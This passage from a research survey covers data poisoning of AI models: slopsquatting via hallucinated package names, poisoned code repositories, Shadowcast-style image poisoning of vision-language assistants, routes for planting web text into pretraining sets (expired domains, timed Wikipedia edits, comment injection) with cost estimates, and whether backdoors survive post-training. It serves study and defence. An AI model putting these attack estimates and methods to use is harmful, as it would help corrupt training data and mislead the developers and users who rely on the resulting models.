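Attackers can also exploit gaps in a model's knowledge without altering its training data. Models sometimes recommend packages that nobody has published, an error called package hallucination. *Importing Phantoms* (2025) also counts as hallucinations any packages first registered after the model's training data ends, since the model cannot have learned about them. An attacker asks a model many programming questions, collects the invented names and publishes malicious packages under them. A developer who later receives the same suggestion and installs the package runs the attacker's code. Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation coined the term "slopsquatting" for this attack, according to *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (2026).

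*The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) repeated a study of how often models from 2023 and 2024 named packages that did not exist. In the original, the average was 5.2% of the packages named by commercial models and 21.7% of those named by open models. Churilov put the same questions to five models released between October 2025 and March 2026 and checked the names against the live Python and JavaScript registries. The rates ranged from 3.6% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 5.0% for GPT-5.4-mini. The one open model, DeepSeek V3.2, had a rate of 4.8%, so the gap between open and commercial models had closed in this small group. Smaller open models can still do much worse. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), the average rate for Python was 24.7% across eight models, some of them very small, and fell to 11.5% when the models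 could look up information.

Attackers benefit when models repeatedly invent the same names. All five of Churilov's models invented the same 104 names, some of which outsiders cannot register. Coding agents have created more such opportunities. *Skills That Don't Exist* (2026) examined invented names for skills, add-ons that give an agent new abilities, and found that in one set-up an attacker could intercept 63% of the false recommendations by registering 25 names. *Beware of Agentic Botnets* (2026) describes how agents that download a repository may also make up its owner's name, which an attacker can then register.

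Few people seem to be registering the names so far. About 1% of the 2,282 names in Churilov's study were registered within roughly six months, and at least one of those packages contained malware. Researchers and defenders also register such names, so the other registrations are not necessarily attacks. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware before the registries removed it.

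Package hallucination attacks exploit a model's limited knowledge. When the model does not know the right package, it invents a plausible name, and the attacker publishes a package under that name. Looking things up helps, which supports this explanation, but limited knowledge is probably not the only cause. More than half of the 104 shared names differ from a real package by a single character, and Churilov suggests that some errors come from tutorials that use a package's informal name. In those cases the model may have learned a common mistake.

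### Thirty repositories against thirty

Suppose 30 public repositories use a package that requires the programmer to choose a security setting. An attacker publishes 30 more, all with the same insecure choice. Assume each repository has one relevant file and the model reproduces the frequencies in its training data, as Krestnikov's models nearly did when errors were consistent.

| What the 30 honest repositories show | Insecure share of examples | Most common choice |
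|---|---|---|
| All 30 use the same secure setting | 50% | A tie |
| 15, 10 and 5 use three different secure settings | 50% | Insecure, by 30 to 15 |
| Only 10 show the setting, and all 10 agree | 75% | Insecure, by 30 to 10 |

In the second case, the attacker needs only 16 repositories to make the insecure setting the most common. Correct code can vary, so consistent poison has an advantage, as it did in image generators.

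The result changes if the package is secure by default and the attacker has to add an option to disable the protection. All 30 honest files then compete with the attacker's files, even if none mentions the option, because each contains a call that ends without it. The first row applies, and the attacker would need more than 30 files to succeed.

The model also has to see enough poisoned files to learn the pattern. In the earlier illustration, the attacker needs max(k, r × c) documents, so 30 files might equal r × c and still be fewer than k. GPT-4o's results suggest that a capable model can learn a function from a few dozen examples. The clean files also help the attacker, because the model learns everything about the call from them except the setting. A model as small as DeepSeekCoder-1.3B might not write either version of the call correctly.

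The poisoned files would also have to pass the developer's filters. Yan and colleagues, for example, collected only repositories with at least 100 stars (GitHub's measure of popularity) and removed duplicate files. Filters like these might reduce thirty copies of one project to a single example, or exclude them all. Even if all 30 got through, the attack could still fail, because the model may have learned from other libraries that the setting is dangerous, or may read the package's documentation before writing the code.

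If all this works in the attacker's favor, 30 repositories could be enough for this package, but they would be too few to matter among the 5.4 million GitHub files that matched a search for pandas. Few people will ask a model for code that uses such an obscure package, however, so the attack makes more sense against a particular company known to depend on it than as a way to reach many victims.

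## Poisoning vision-language assistants with few image-text pairs

An attacker can corrupt a vision-language assistant's answers to questions about pictures by poisoning its training images, the accompanying text, or both. In one attack, about 50 poisoned pairs were enough to make an assistant mistake Donald Trump for Joe Biden. However, the researchers mixed those pairs into a fine-tuning set so small that any subject in it would have been rare, and no study of these assistants seems to have compared common targets with rare ones.

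### How an assistant learns to answer questions about pictures

*Under the Skin* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual design of a vision-language assistant. An image encoder turns a picture into a series of vectors, or lists of numbers. A connector converts these into the kind of vectors a language model uses for words. The language model then processes the converted picture and the user's question as a single sequence and writes an answer.

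Developers usually start with a pretrained encoder, often from CLIP or a similar model, and a pretrained language model. They then use visual instruction tuning, which trains the assistant on pictures paired with instructions and good responses. At this stage, they typically keep the encoder fixed and train the connector, the language model or both. Some also add preference training.

Poison can enter at any of these stages. The encoder and the language model may already be poisoned from pretraining. *ProjLens* (2026) reports that developers often get more data for instruction tuning by crawling the web or paying outside firms to label pictures. Poison in one kind of data can also affect how the assistant handles another. Wang and colleagues took assistants that already had a backdoor with a text trigger and activated it by altering a picture instead. This works because the language model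 receives pictures and words in the same form, but the attacker needs access to the model's parameters.

### Poisoning the image encoder

The earliest of these attacks targeted the encoder. CLIP learns by contrastive training, which pulls the vector for a picture towards the vector for its caption and pushes it away from the vectors for other captions. To get one picture misclassified as a basketball, Carlini and Terzis paired it with many different captions about basketball. With a single caption, the model could have fitted the pair by changing how it represented the caption, but with many captions it is easier to change how it represents the picture, as the attacker intends.

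The attack succeeded 40% of the time with three poisoned pairs among 3 million, but 20% of the time with 15 among 15 million. The fraction of poisoned pairs was the same and their number was higher, so a fixed number may not be enough as datasets grow. But the two datasets also had different contents, so size may not explain the drop.

Carlini and Terzis tested dataset size more directly in their backdoor experiments, keeping the number of pictures with the trigger patch at 300 while varying the dataset from 50,000 pairs to 3 million. The backdoor remained about equally strong, as measured by how similarly the encoder represented different pictures with the patch. With 75 poisoned pictures, it stayed strong up to a million pairs and weakened at two and three million. This was an early sign that dataset size has little effect on a backdoor once there are enough poisoned examples. Souly and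 colleagues found the same in language models four years later. Larger encoders were also easier to attack. The backdoor never worked with 1 million parameters, worked only sometimes with 5 million, and worked consistently with 30 million.

Later, *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Multimodal Encoders* (2022) tested attacks on both the image and text sides of the model. *ToxicTextCLIP* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) found that concept sparsity can hinder an attacker. An attacker who wants a picture misclassified as a hare needs captions about hares, and the usual method takes them from existing data. In a collection of about a million image-caption pairs, more than half of the 1,000 categories in ImageNet, a standard set of labelled pictures, had fewer than 30 suitable captions. Yao and colleagues generated new captions instead, and their attack on single pictures succeeded up to 95.83% of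 the time.

A poisoned encoder can affect every assistant built on it. The survey *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) describes an attack that compromised a shared encoder and caused hallucinations and attacker-chosen behaviour in the models that used it, without changing their language models. Encoders can also pick up backdoors by accident. In *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) found an unintentional backdoor in Conceptual Captions, the 3-million-pair dataset that Carlini and Terzis used. A popular open model from the OpenCLIP project had learned this backdoor.

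### Shadowcast

In *Shadowcast*, Xu, Yao and colleagues (2024) applied the attack to visual instruction tuning. They wanted an assistant to give wrong answers to ordinary questions about unaltered pictures, with no trigger. Two of their attacks made it misidentify Trump as Biden and a car's check-engine light as its low-fuel light. The other two were meant to produce persuasive but misleading descriptions of hamburgers and fries as healthy food, and of video games as good for children's physical health.

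To make a poisoned pair for the first attack, the researchers took a photograph of Biden and had an assistant describe it. A language model then rewrote the description to name Biden. For the persuasive attacks, it also added reasons, such as the vitamins and fibre in a healthy meal. Finally, the researchers used the same kind of pixel changes as *Nightshade* (2023) to make the encoder represent the photograph much like one of Trump.

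These changes keep every colour value within about 3% of its original, so a person sees an ordinary photograph of Biden with an accurate caption. But the assistant receives an encoder output close to the one for Trump, and learns to respond to it with "Biden". Each picture took about 86 seconds to make on one graphics card.

*Nightshade*, however, alters pictures of the subject under attack, because it targets image generators, which learn to turn words into pictures. Shadowcast targets assistants that learn to turn pictures into words, so it alters pictures of the subject that the assistant is meant to name by mistake. To make an assistant identify Trump as Biden, for example, it alters pictures of Biden. All of the poison looks like material about Biden, so a developer who inspected every training pair that mentioned Trump or seemed to show him would find none of it.

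Xu and colleagues added between 5 and 200 poisoned pairs to 3,500 clean ones and fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5, an open assistant with 7 billion parameters. With 30 poisoned pairs, the two misnaming attacks succeeded on more than 60% of new pictures. With more than 50, the success rate was over 95% for the Trump attack and over 80% for the engine light attack. Scores on two general visual question answering tests hardly changed.

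The persuasive attacks also worked, but their results are harder to interpret. Even without poison, LLaVA-1.5 described video games as good for physical health for about half of the test pictures, so the attack had less to change. When asked about a hamburger and fries, one poisoned model said the picture showed fresh vegetables, including tomatoes, cucumbers and lettuce. That is closer to mistaking one food for another than to arguing that hamburgers are healthy. Some answers about video games were closer to the intended persuasion, since they acknowledged the game and praised its benefits for hand-eye coordination. Human raters found the answers coherent, though they rated the poisoned model's answers about junk food as slightly less relevant to the pictures.

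An attacker may not know which encoder a developer will use, so Xu and colleagues made poisoned pairs with two other assistants, InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-v2, and used them against LLaVA-1.5, which has a different encoder, connector and language model. The attacks were weaker but generally still worked, and they succeeded more often with more poison. The exception was the junk-food attack with poison made for MiniGPT-v2. Randomly cropping and resizing the training pictures did not stop Shadowcast, and compressing them as JPEGs stopped only one of the four attacks.

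### Attacks on newer assistants

Shadowcast's method works much less well in preference training. In *DPOison-VL*, Jian and Yang (2026) attacked this stage in newer open assistants, including Qwen3-VL. A typical poisoned example paired a photograph of Biden with two answers, one naming Biden and the other Trump, and marked the correct answer as better. They altered the photograph so that learning this preference would push the model towards calling Trump Biden. To do this, they matched the direction in which the example would change the model's parameters to the direction that would produce the wrong answer. This requires a copy of the model, which an attacker can get if the developer starts from published parameters.

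They added the poison to 12,283 clean preference pairs. The table shows their results for the version of Qwen3-VL with 2 billion parameters.

| Attack | Trump called Biden | Red car called blue | Red traffic light called green |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison as a share of the clean pairs | 2% (about 246 pairs) | 5% (about 614) | 2% (about 246) |
| Jian and Yang's method | 79.8% | 66.5% | 98.0% |
| Marking the wrong answer as better | 83.8% | 64.0% | 98.5% |
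| Matching encoder outputs, as in Shadowcast | 12.5% | 1.8% | 2.2% |

The hidden attack worked about as well as openly marking wrong answers as better, which a human reviewer could catch. Model size had no consistent effect. The 2-billion-parameter version was easier to attack on traffic lights, and the 8-billion-parameter version on cars.

Other recent attacks use triggers or have different aims. *Once Poisoned, Arbitrarily Controlled* (2026) describes a programmable backdoor for vision-language models. In *Concept-Guided Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Models* (2025), the success rate of one attack on BLIP-2, an older model, rose from 16.7% to 60% when the poison fraction increased from 1% to 2%. This looks like a threshold, but the result doesn't separate the effect of the poison fraction from that of the poison count, which also doubled.

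*Loss Landscape Poisoning* (2026) aimed to make assistants reveal private training data. It added 100 poisoned examples for each of 100 secrets to a larger training set of 200,000 examples, and the rate at which the secrets could be extracted rose from 1–7% to 98%. The poison for each secret was only about 0.05% of the clean data, far below the fractions in Shadowcast. But revealing a secret is a different task from misnaming a well-known person, and few or no other training examples contradict a secret.

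### Silent Branding and rare phrases

*Silent Branding Attack* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2025) makes the most explicit use of concept sparsity, but it targets image generators, not assistants. The researchers wanted generators to add a company's logo to pictures when nobody had asked for it. They had noticed that a generator reproduces any pattern that recurs in its training pictures, even if the captions never mention it. They therefore used an automated process to blend logos into existing pictures where they would look natural, on objects such as backpacks, and left the captions unchanged. Human reviewers rejected few of these pictures as manipulated.

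The researchers fine-tuned SDXL on 3,000 pictures and counted how often the logo appeared in pictures the model generated. They then tried two ways of tying the logo to particular words. In one, they added "4K, high quality" to the captions of the poisoned pictures only. In the other, they put the logo only into pictures of backpacks.

| Share of training pictures with the logo | No trigger | "4K, high quality" | "backpack" |
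|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Not tested | 6.5% | 8.5% |
| 5% | Not tested | 45.5% | 48.5% |
| 10% | Not tested | 51.5% | 61.0% |
| 25% | 10.5% | 65.0% | 78.5% |
| 50% | 25.6% | Not tested | Not tested |
| 100% | 45.0% | Not tested | Not tested |

With a trigger, 150 poisoned pictures were as effective as 3,000 without one, which Jang and colleagues attribute to concept sparsity. They say the ideal trigger is rare in training captions, so few clean pictures interfere with the attack, but common in users' prompts, so many people set it off.

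Unlike an attack on a rare concept, the attack without a trigger competes with every clean picture in the training set, because the logo is meant to appear whatever the prompt. If the number of clean pictures matters, this attack should depend on the poison fraction. Results from Jang and colleagues suggest that it does, although their study does not make the comparison. They repeated the experiment with only 78 tarot cards. With logos in 25%, 50% and 100% of the cards, the generator reproduced them in 14.3%, 21.3% and 39.7% of new pictures. These rates are close to those for the larger set, although the poison counts were about 38 times lower. The generator made more passes over the cards (50, compared with 20), but still processed far fewer poisoned pictures in total.

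This result fits the earlier formula, in which the poison needed depends on how much clean data competes with it, but the experiment doesn't compare rare words with common ones. "4K, high quality" was rare only because the researchers kept it out of the clean captions, and the generator's pretraining data probably contained the phrase many times. The result therefore shows the benefit of using a phrase that is rare in the fine-tuning data, whatever its frequency in pretraining.

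### How common the targets were

Small fine-tuning sets contain few examples of almost any subject. If dogs were as common as they are in LAION-Aesthetic's captions, Shadowcast's 3,500 clean pairs would include three or four dogs, and Jian and Yang's 12,283 would include about 12. Even for a subject this popular, fifty poisoned pairs would outnumber the clean pictures in Shadowcast's set by more than ten to one. These experiments therefore can't show whether a subject that is common in the training data is better protected.

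They also don't show how much poison a larger fine-tuning set would require, because Xu and colleagues varied the amount of poison in the Shadowcast experiments but always used the same 3,500 clean pairs. Fifty poisoned pairs are about 1.4% of that number. If the attack's success depends on the number of poisoned pairs, an attacker would still need only 50 for a set of a million, but if it depends on the fraction, the attacker would need about 14,000.

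However, the targets were presumably common in pretraining data, since Trump is one of the most photographed people alive and red cars and traffic lights are everyday sights. The attacks still succeeded, as poison pills did against facts about Nvidia.

No study of attacks on assistants appears to have varied how common the target was in pretraining. Carlini and Terzis chose their target pictures and wrong labels at random, but did not report whether common labels were easier or harder to use. Nightshade related success to the frequency of the concept, but only in image generators. Comparing targets within one study does not isolate the effect of frequency. On the smaller Qwen3-VL, for example, making the model misname Trump took less poison than making it misname the colour of a car, but the two tasks differ in much more than frequency.

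Researchers could run the missing comparison with an open encoder whose training data is public. They could choose people who appear in 100, 10,000 and a million of its training pictures, and use the same number of poisoned pairs for each person during instruction tuning. They would also have to decide which training data to count appearances in, because an assistant's ability to identify someone depends on the encoder's training pictures, the pairs used to train the connector, and the language model's training text about that person.

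People who appear in few training images might not be the easiest targets, even though there would be fewer clean pictures of them to counteract the poison. Shadowcast works on new photographs of Trump because the encoder represents different pictures of him in similar ways. If the encoder was trained on only a few pictures of someone, it may not represent two photographs of that person similarly, and poison based on one set of photographs might then fail on others.

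## How planted text gets into a training set

Most poisoning experiments add the poison directly to the training data. An attacker who can only publish on the web has to rely on crawlers to collect it, and most of what crawlers collect never reaches a finished training set. The inclusion probability is the chance that text planted on a web page ends up in the training set. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Victoria Graf and colleagues estimate it at about 0.13% for comments posted on other people's websites.

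### Expired domains and timed edits

The first practical attacks avoided this uncertainty by targeting datasets whose contents an attacker could predict. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues described two of them in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*. One, the picture-swapping attack on LAION-400M, works because the dataset holds only captions and web addresses. Each developer downloads the pictures later, when some of the domains have expired and anyone can buy them. The researchers calculated that an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 pictures, for $60 a year. They bought some of the domains and logged more than 800 dataset downloads that a real attacker could have poisoned.

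The researchers found no sign that anyone had used the attack. Six datasets have since added cryptographic hashes, digital fingerprints that reveal whether a picture has changed. The check also rejects pictures with harmless changes, such as resizing. In one older dataset, 2.9 million pictures were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original fingerprints.

The second attack exploits the snapshots of Wikipedia that many developers train on. The snapshot program copies articles in a predictable order, so an attacker can make a false edit just before the program copies the chosen article. The edit stays in the snapshot even if an editor later reverts it. The researchers estimated that an attacker could poison 6.5% of English articles this way. For other languages, the estimates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. The edits cost nothing, but bans and limits on editing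 would probably keep a real attack well below these rates.

Wikipedia supplies only 0.067% of the documents in OLMo 3's data pool, according to Graf and colleagues. Nearly all the rest are ordinary crawled pages.

### From crawl to training set

Many developers start with the free archive of Common Crawl, a small nonprofit. Common Crawl reports that its October 2026 crawl contains 2.16 billion pages. *Common Crawl's Impact on Generative AI* (Baack, 2024) quotes its main crawl engineer as saying that the archive covers a very small part of the web. Some sites also tell crawlers to stay away. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets* (2025) suggests that uneven blocking may skew training data towards low-quality or polarised content. If reliable sites block crawlers more often, the number of clean examples of a subject falls while the number of poisoned ones stays the same.

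After the crawl, an extraction program removes menus and page code and keeps the main text. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes the next steps in processing text from 104 Common Crawl archives.

| Step | What it removes | Documents left |
|---|---|---|
| Text extraction | Menus and page code | 252.6 billion |
| Rule-based and language filters | Blocklisted sites, very short or long pages, repetitive text, text not in English | 38.8 billion |
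| Exact deduplication | Identical copies | 12.8 billion |
| Near-duplicate removal | Pages that are almost the same | 9.8 billion |
| Removal of repeated passages | Passages of 500 bytes or more that occur elsewhere | 9.7 billion |
| Quality and topic selection | Mostly low-scoring pages | 3.15 billion |

About 1.2% of the documents reached the final mix. Many of the others were duplicates, so a distinct page has a better than 1.2% chance of being included.

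Deduplication hinders an attacker who publishes the same page on many sites, but it could help one who makes small changes to genuine pages. OLMo 3's developers kept the page that Common Crawl had collected most recently from each set of near-duplicates. If the crawler reached a poison pill like those of Peng and colleagues after the original article, the pill could replace the article in the training set, adding a poisoned page and removing a clean one. Nobody appears to have tested whether this happens.

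In the last step, the developers also repeated the highest-scoring pages up to seven times, so a planted page with a high score could appear seven times in the training set.

None of these steps checks whether a page is true. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, examined Poison Fountain, a service that website owners use to feed AI crawlers fluent text and code with deliberate errors. They checked a sample by hand and found at least one defect in 69.6% of the text documents and 66.5% of the code documents. They then ran the service's output through their reproductions of four public filtering pipelines. The code passed 93.6% of the time, compared with 95.0% for ordinary code from GitHub.

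The Poison Fountain text passed 50.8% of the time with the rules for C4, 13.0% with those for FineWeb, and 0.1% with those for DCLM-Baseline. Most of the rejected text failed a rule that requires most words to contain a letter, and real technical documentation failed it even more often. DCLM-Baseline also filters out most text of any kind. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) found that it keeps 2.1% of its original pool. Used alone, DCLM-Baseline's quality classifier would have accepted 42.6% of the Poison Fountain text, compared with 11.2% of real English pages from a raw crawl. An attacker who wrote ordinary prose might therefore get much more than 0.1% of it through.

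Small changes in format can affect whether a web page passes a training-data filter more than its content does. Zhang and colleagues filled web pages with computer-generated nonsense, and 91.9% of the pages passed the FineWeb filters. When they left out the full stops at the ends of paragraphs, 16.4% passed.

The researchers also traced one planted page into a published dataset. The page came from Nepenthes, a program that traps crawlers in an endless maze of nonsense pages. Common Crawl had collected 36 pages from the maze in two crawls that feed FineWeb, and the researchers found one of them among FineWeb's 443 million documents from those crawls. Their reproduction of the pipeline kept 3.0% of archived maze pages, which predicts that about one of the 36 would get through. A single page is weak evidence, but it suggests that such simulations are roughly accurate.

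At these rates, an attacker with a website of Poison Fountain text would need about 500 crawled pages to get 250 into a dataset like C4, 1,900 for FineWeb and 250,000 for DCLM-Baseline. The crawler also has to capture the text. Zhang and colleagues checked eight web addresses that Reddit users had identified as serving Poison Fountain text, and Common Crawl had captured it from only three.

### Comments on other people's pages

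An attacker can avoid building websites by posting comments on existing ones. Graf and colleagues calculated the inclusion probability for this route as the product of three measured terms:

P(inclusion) = P(page accepts comments) × P(comment survives extraction) × P(page passes the filters)

= 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%.

For the first term, they scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl and detected comments on 3.4%. They replaced existing comments in the stored pages with poisoned questions and answers averaging 37.5 words, without posting anything on real websites. The extraction program kept 71.9% of these. Then they applied OLMo 3's filters. The general rules passed 28.8% of the pages, the English-language filters passed 40.4% of those, and the quality filter passed 47.1% of the rest, so 5.5% of the pages passed every filter.

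Souly and colleagues needed 250 poisoned documents to plant a backdoor. Getting that many into the data would take

250 / 0.0013 ≈ 190,000 attempted pages.

This figure includes pages that don't accept comments. An attacker who looked for comment forms first would need to post on only about 6,300 pages, a small task for an automated program.

The true numbers are probably higher. A stored page with a comment section doesn't show whether a moderator or spam filter would have blocked the comment. In another count by Graf and colleagues, only about 23% of pages with comment systems let people post without an account. If the attacker used only those, the number of attempted pages would rise to roughly 820,000. The sample also came from pages that Common Crawl had already visited, and the crawler would have to return after the attacker had posted. The 250 documents in the backdoor experiment each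 contained hundreds of tokens of gibberish, while these comments were short and fluent, so the calculation combines measurements of two kinds of poison.

The filters score whole pages, so whether a comment survives depends mostly on the page around it. Pages with their original comments passed 7.2% of the time, not much more often than the poisoned pages. Using GPT-4.1 to reword comments over several rounds to get past the filters did not significantly improve survival. Document-level deduplication had no effect because each comment was on a different page. At 37.5 words, the comments would also be too short for the step that removes repeated passages of 500 bytes or more.

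Placing text on other people's pages through advertisements fails at extraction. Graf and colleagues found more than a million advertising slots in Common Crawl. None contained a text advertisement, and 92.9% were empty placeholders. Advertising networks fill these slots with JavaScript, code that runs in a visitor's browser, and Common Crawl doesn't run it. When the researchers loaded 10,000 pages in a real browser, most of the advertisements appeared, but usually in separate frames whose text does not become part of the page. About 5.6% of the slots put text on the page, but advertisers had written none of it.

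### Rewriting as a filter on poison

Some developers have a language model rewrite web pages before training on them. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) describes a dataset of 486 billion tokens produced this way. Graf and colleagues tested how rewriting affects poison. They added four kinds of poison to pages that had passed the filters, then had GPT-4o-mini paraphrase each paragraph in the style of Wikipedia.

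The last column of the table is calculated from their results. The calculation assumes that the developer rewrites all the text and that each kind of poison gets through the earlier steps as often as the comments did.

| Poison | What had to survive | Survival rate | Attempted pages for 250 documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim that one brand is better than another | The claim | 65.3% | Nearly 300,000 |
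| Harmful answer after a trigger | The trigger | 6.7% | 2.8 million |
| Gibberish after a trigger | Both | 1.2% | 16 million |
| Repetition of the user's words after a trigger | The exact repetition | 1.0% | 19 million |

The harmful answers survived rewriting 70.0% of the time, but the backdoor does not work without its trigger. Rewriting is therefore most effective against invented triggers, which need the fewest poisoned documents. It is much less effective against fact corruption, because a good paraphrase keeps the original's claims.

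Newer rewriting methods may preserve more planted text. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) trains its rewriting model to stay faithful to the source, which should make it more likely to repeat a planted claim. *Synthetic Rewriting as a Quality Multiplier* (2026) describes REWIRE, a method that rewrites low-quality pages that filters would otherwise discard, so a planted page that would have been filtered out could still enter the training set. In *Recycling the Web* (2025), adding REWIRE's text to the training data raised a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on a truthfulness test from 23.4% to 26.6%, but that test does not measure whether planted claims survive.

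Poison spreads less easily through synthetic data that consists of a model's answers to questions. Liang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Virus Infection Attack on LLMs*, found poison in fewer than 0.1% of the answers that poisoned models gave to ordinary questions, because so few of the questions touched the poisoned subject. In one set of 939,343 questions, only 0.09% did. A rare subject would presumably come up even less often. But the same researchers found that poison embedded in otherwise ordinary training examples could still spread to the next model.

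### What poisoned comments did to models

Graf and colleagues also trained models on poisoned text targeting three pairs of competitors: Citroën and Renault, Boeing and Airbus, and Pfizer and Moderna. For each pair they wrote 60 short questions and answers that favoured one side, using 40 for training and 20 for testing. The test measured how often a model gave a higher probability to an answer that favoured the attacker's choice than to the same answer with the names swapped. The table shows the change in this rate, in percentage points, from an unpoisoned model of the same size, before and after instruction tuning on clean data.

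| Parameters | 0.001% poison, before | 0.001% poison, after | 0.1% poison, before | 0.1% poison, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | +3.0 | +1.8 | +18.6 | +7.4 |
| 150 million | +4.7 | +3.1 | +20.1 | +5.6 |
| 260 million | +6.5 | +4.2 | +19.6 | +4.9 |
| 709 million | +11.1 | +1.5 | +20.7 | +0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | +11.2 | +2.3 | +19.0 | +2.6 |

The results at lower poison fractions suggest that the effect depends on the number of poisoned tokens rather than their share of the training data. Each model trained on about 40 tokens per parameter, so at any given fraction the larger models saw more poison. At a fraction of 0.01%, the 65-million-parameter model saw about 260,000 poisoned tokens, and its preference shifted by 9.5 points. At 0.001%, the 709-million-parameter model saw about 280,000, and its preference shifted by 11.1 points. At 0.1%, the shift before tuning was stable across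 model sizes, but this may simply reflect a ceiling of about 20 points.

This fits poorly with the idea that well-known subjects need a fixed fraction of poison. One possible explanation is that larger models learn more from each example. Another is that the poison may have had little direct competition, because although the brands are famous, few honest pages say outright that Renault is better than Citroën. Because all the targets are well known, the experiment can't show whether rare ones would be easier to poison.

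An attacker would have to try far more pages if success depends on the poisoned fraction of the training data rather than on the absolute amount of poisoned text. At the lowest fraction, the 1.3-billion-parameter model saw about 520,000 poisoned tokens, or roughly 10,000 comments of 50 tokens each. To get that many comments into a training set, the attacker would have to try about 7.5 million pages. The same fraction of OLMo 3's 5.93 trillion training tokens would be more than a million comments, which would require trying nearly 900 million pages.

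How much of the shift survived instruction tuning also depended on the poison's format. The table shows results for poison written as a chat between a user and an assistant. In the largest model, poison with plain question-and-answer labels still shifted preferences by 2.2 points after tuning, while poison without labels, which looks most like an ordinary comment, had no measurable effect. But paraphrasing kept the question-and-answer format, whose effect best survives tuning, in only 34.3% of documents.

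### Propaganda in Common Crawl

Propagandists have already published text on this scale. The Pravda network republishes material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin Telegram channels. Nelly P. (2026), in *Introducing our new Pravda network dataset*, counts more than 15 million articles on 88 websites in 47 languages. In April 2026, the Digital Forensic Research Lab of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, audited the network's presence in training data, which is separate from its influence on chatbots that search the web.

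DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* reports that Common Crawl held 37 pages from the network's English-language site in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later. The site publishes a list of its pages, which makes them easy for crawlers to find. Even so, 40,000 pages would be less than 0.002% of a single recent crawl. DFRLab writes that these pages will "almost certainly" skew future models, but it could not test this because the model it examined, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, was trained on data that ended in December 2023, before the network had published most of its articles.

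DFRLab tested older material by giving the model the opening of an article and checking whether it continued with the original text. The model reproduced almost word for word a January 2023 article from RT, the Russian state broadcaster, about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times. DFRLab thinks the repeated copies explain the result, but deduplication could have reduced them to one, and reprints on other sites may have helped the model memorize it.

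Common Crawl had also archived nearly 10,000 pages from Reliable Russian News, part of a Russian campaign called Doppelgänger, but none of DFRLab's tests found any trace of them in the model. Meta's filters may have removed them, or the model may have been trained on them without memorising their wording. A model can learn a claim from an article it can't recite, and being able to recite an article doesn't mean it will repeat the article's claims when answering questions. The audit is therefore better evidence of which texts reached the training data than of how the model would answer users' questions.

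A third operation, Glassbridge, is a group of Chinese public relations firms whose websites load their articles with JavaScript, so the pages DFRLab checked in Common Crawl contained no article text. But Glassbridge's press releases were ordinary web text, and the model could reproduce some of them almost word for word.

### Small languages and rare subjects

The same number of planted pages makes up a much larger share of the text in a small language. In *FineWeb2*, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2025) filtered almost 100 Common Crawl archives into a dataset covering 1,868 combinations of language and script. Only 474 have more than 1,000 documents. In any of the others, 250 planted pages would make up at least a fifth of the documents, and in the 642 with 100 documents or fewer, they would outnumber the rest by at least five to two. By comparison, 250 pages would be about 0.000008% of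 the documents in OLMo 3's English web data.

The little text these languages have often comes from very few sources. In 70% of the combinations, more than half the documents come from sites related to the Bible or Wikipedia. This makes timed Wikipedia edits more useful to an attacker. Carlini and colleagues also found that most of the smaller Wikipedias they studied were easier to poison than the English one.

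Filtering also tends to be weaker for languages with less data. The developers of *Apertus* (2025), an open multilingual model, applied extra quality and toxicity filters only to the 20 languages with the most data. *MameLoshnLM* (2026) found that 29.8% of the Yiddish documents in mC4, a widely used multilingual dataset, were machine translations. If that much machine-translated text can get in by accident, a few hundred planted pages would be unlikely to stand out.

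Nobody seems to have measured how likely comments in languages other than English are to end up in a training set, and the probability could be lower than for English. Small languages have fewer pages for an attacker to comment on, and automatic tools often misidentify them. Penedo and colleagues added a filter that drops pages without words distinctive to the language, which would remove some carelessly written poison. Training data for English-only models such as OLMo 3 excludes non-English pages.

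Rare subjects in English offer a similar advantage, and an attacker can post comments about a minor politician on pages about other things. Suppose three genuine documents in the training data state where the politician was born. At Graf and colleagues' rate, an attacker could add 30 documents that give a false birthplace by commenting on about 760 pages. If 100,000 genuine documents stated a fact, matching that number would require comments on about 2.5 million pages. Thirty documents may be too few for a model to learn the false birthplace at all, since very small models in one experiment needed around 300 exposures to learn most of the invented facts. But an attacker could add 300 documents by commenting on only about 7,600 pages.

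## What later training does to planted behaviour

Behaviour planted during pretraining still has to survive post-training. Developers choose post-training data far more carefully than web text, and an attacker who only publishes on the web cannot add to it. Post-training also teaches the model new habits, such as answering in a fixed chat format and refusing harmful requests, which could displace the planted behaviour. However, clean post-training data hardly ever contains a rare trigger or mentions an obscure person, so it may leave the planted association intact.

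### Erasing something the data never mentions

In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors, each triggered by three random words, in several open models and tested how well further training removed them. In Llama 3.1 8B, the backdoors kept working after a short run on clean web text, about 84 million tokens. When the researchers repeated the run with one trigger inserted into 1% of the samples, or about 200, and left the ordinary text after it unchanged, the training suppressed the backdoor.

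Some of these runs also suppressed backdoors whose triggers were not in the training data. Removing a trigger that switched the model to German also weakened one that switched it to French, presumably because both used the same parts of the model. Clean training can therefore erase a backdoor without including its trigger if it changes something the backdoor relies on.

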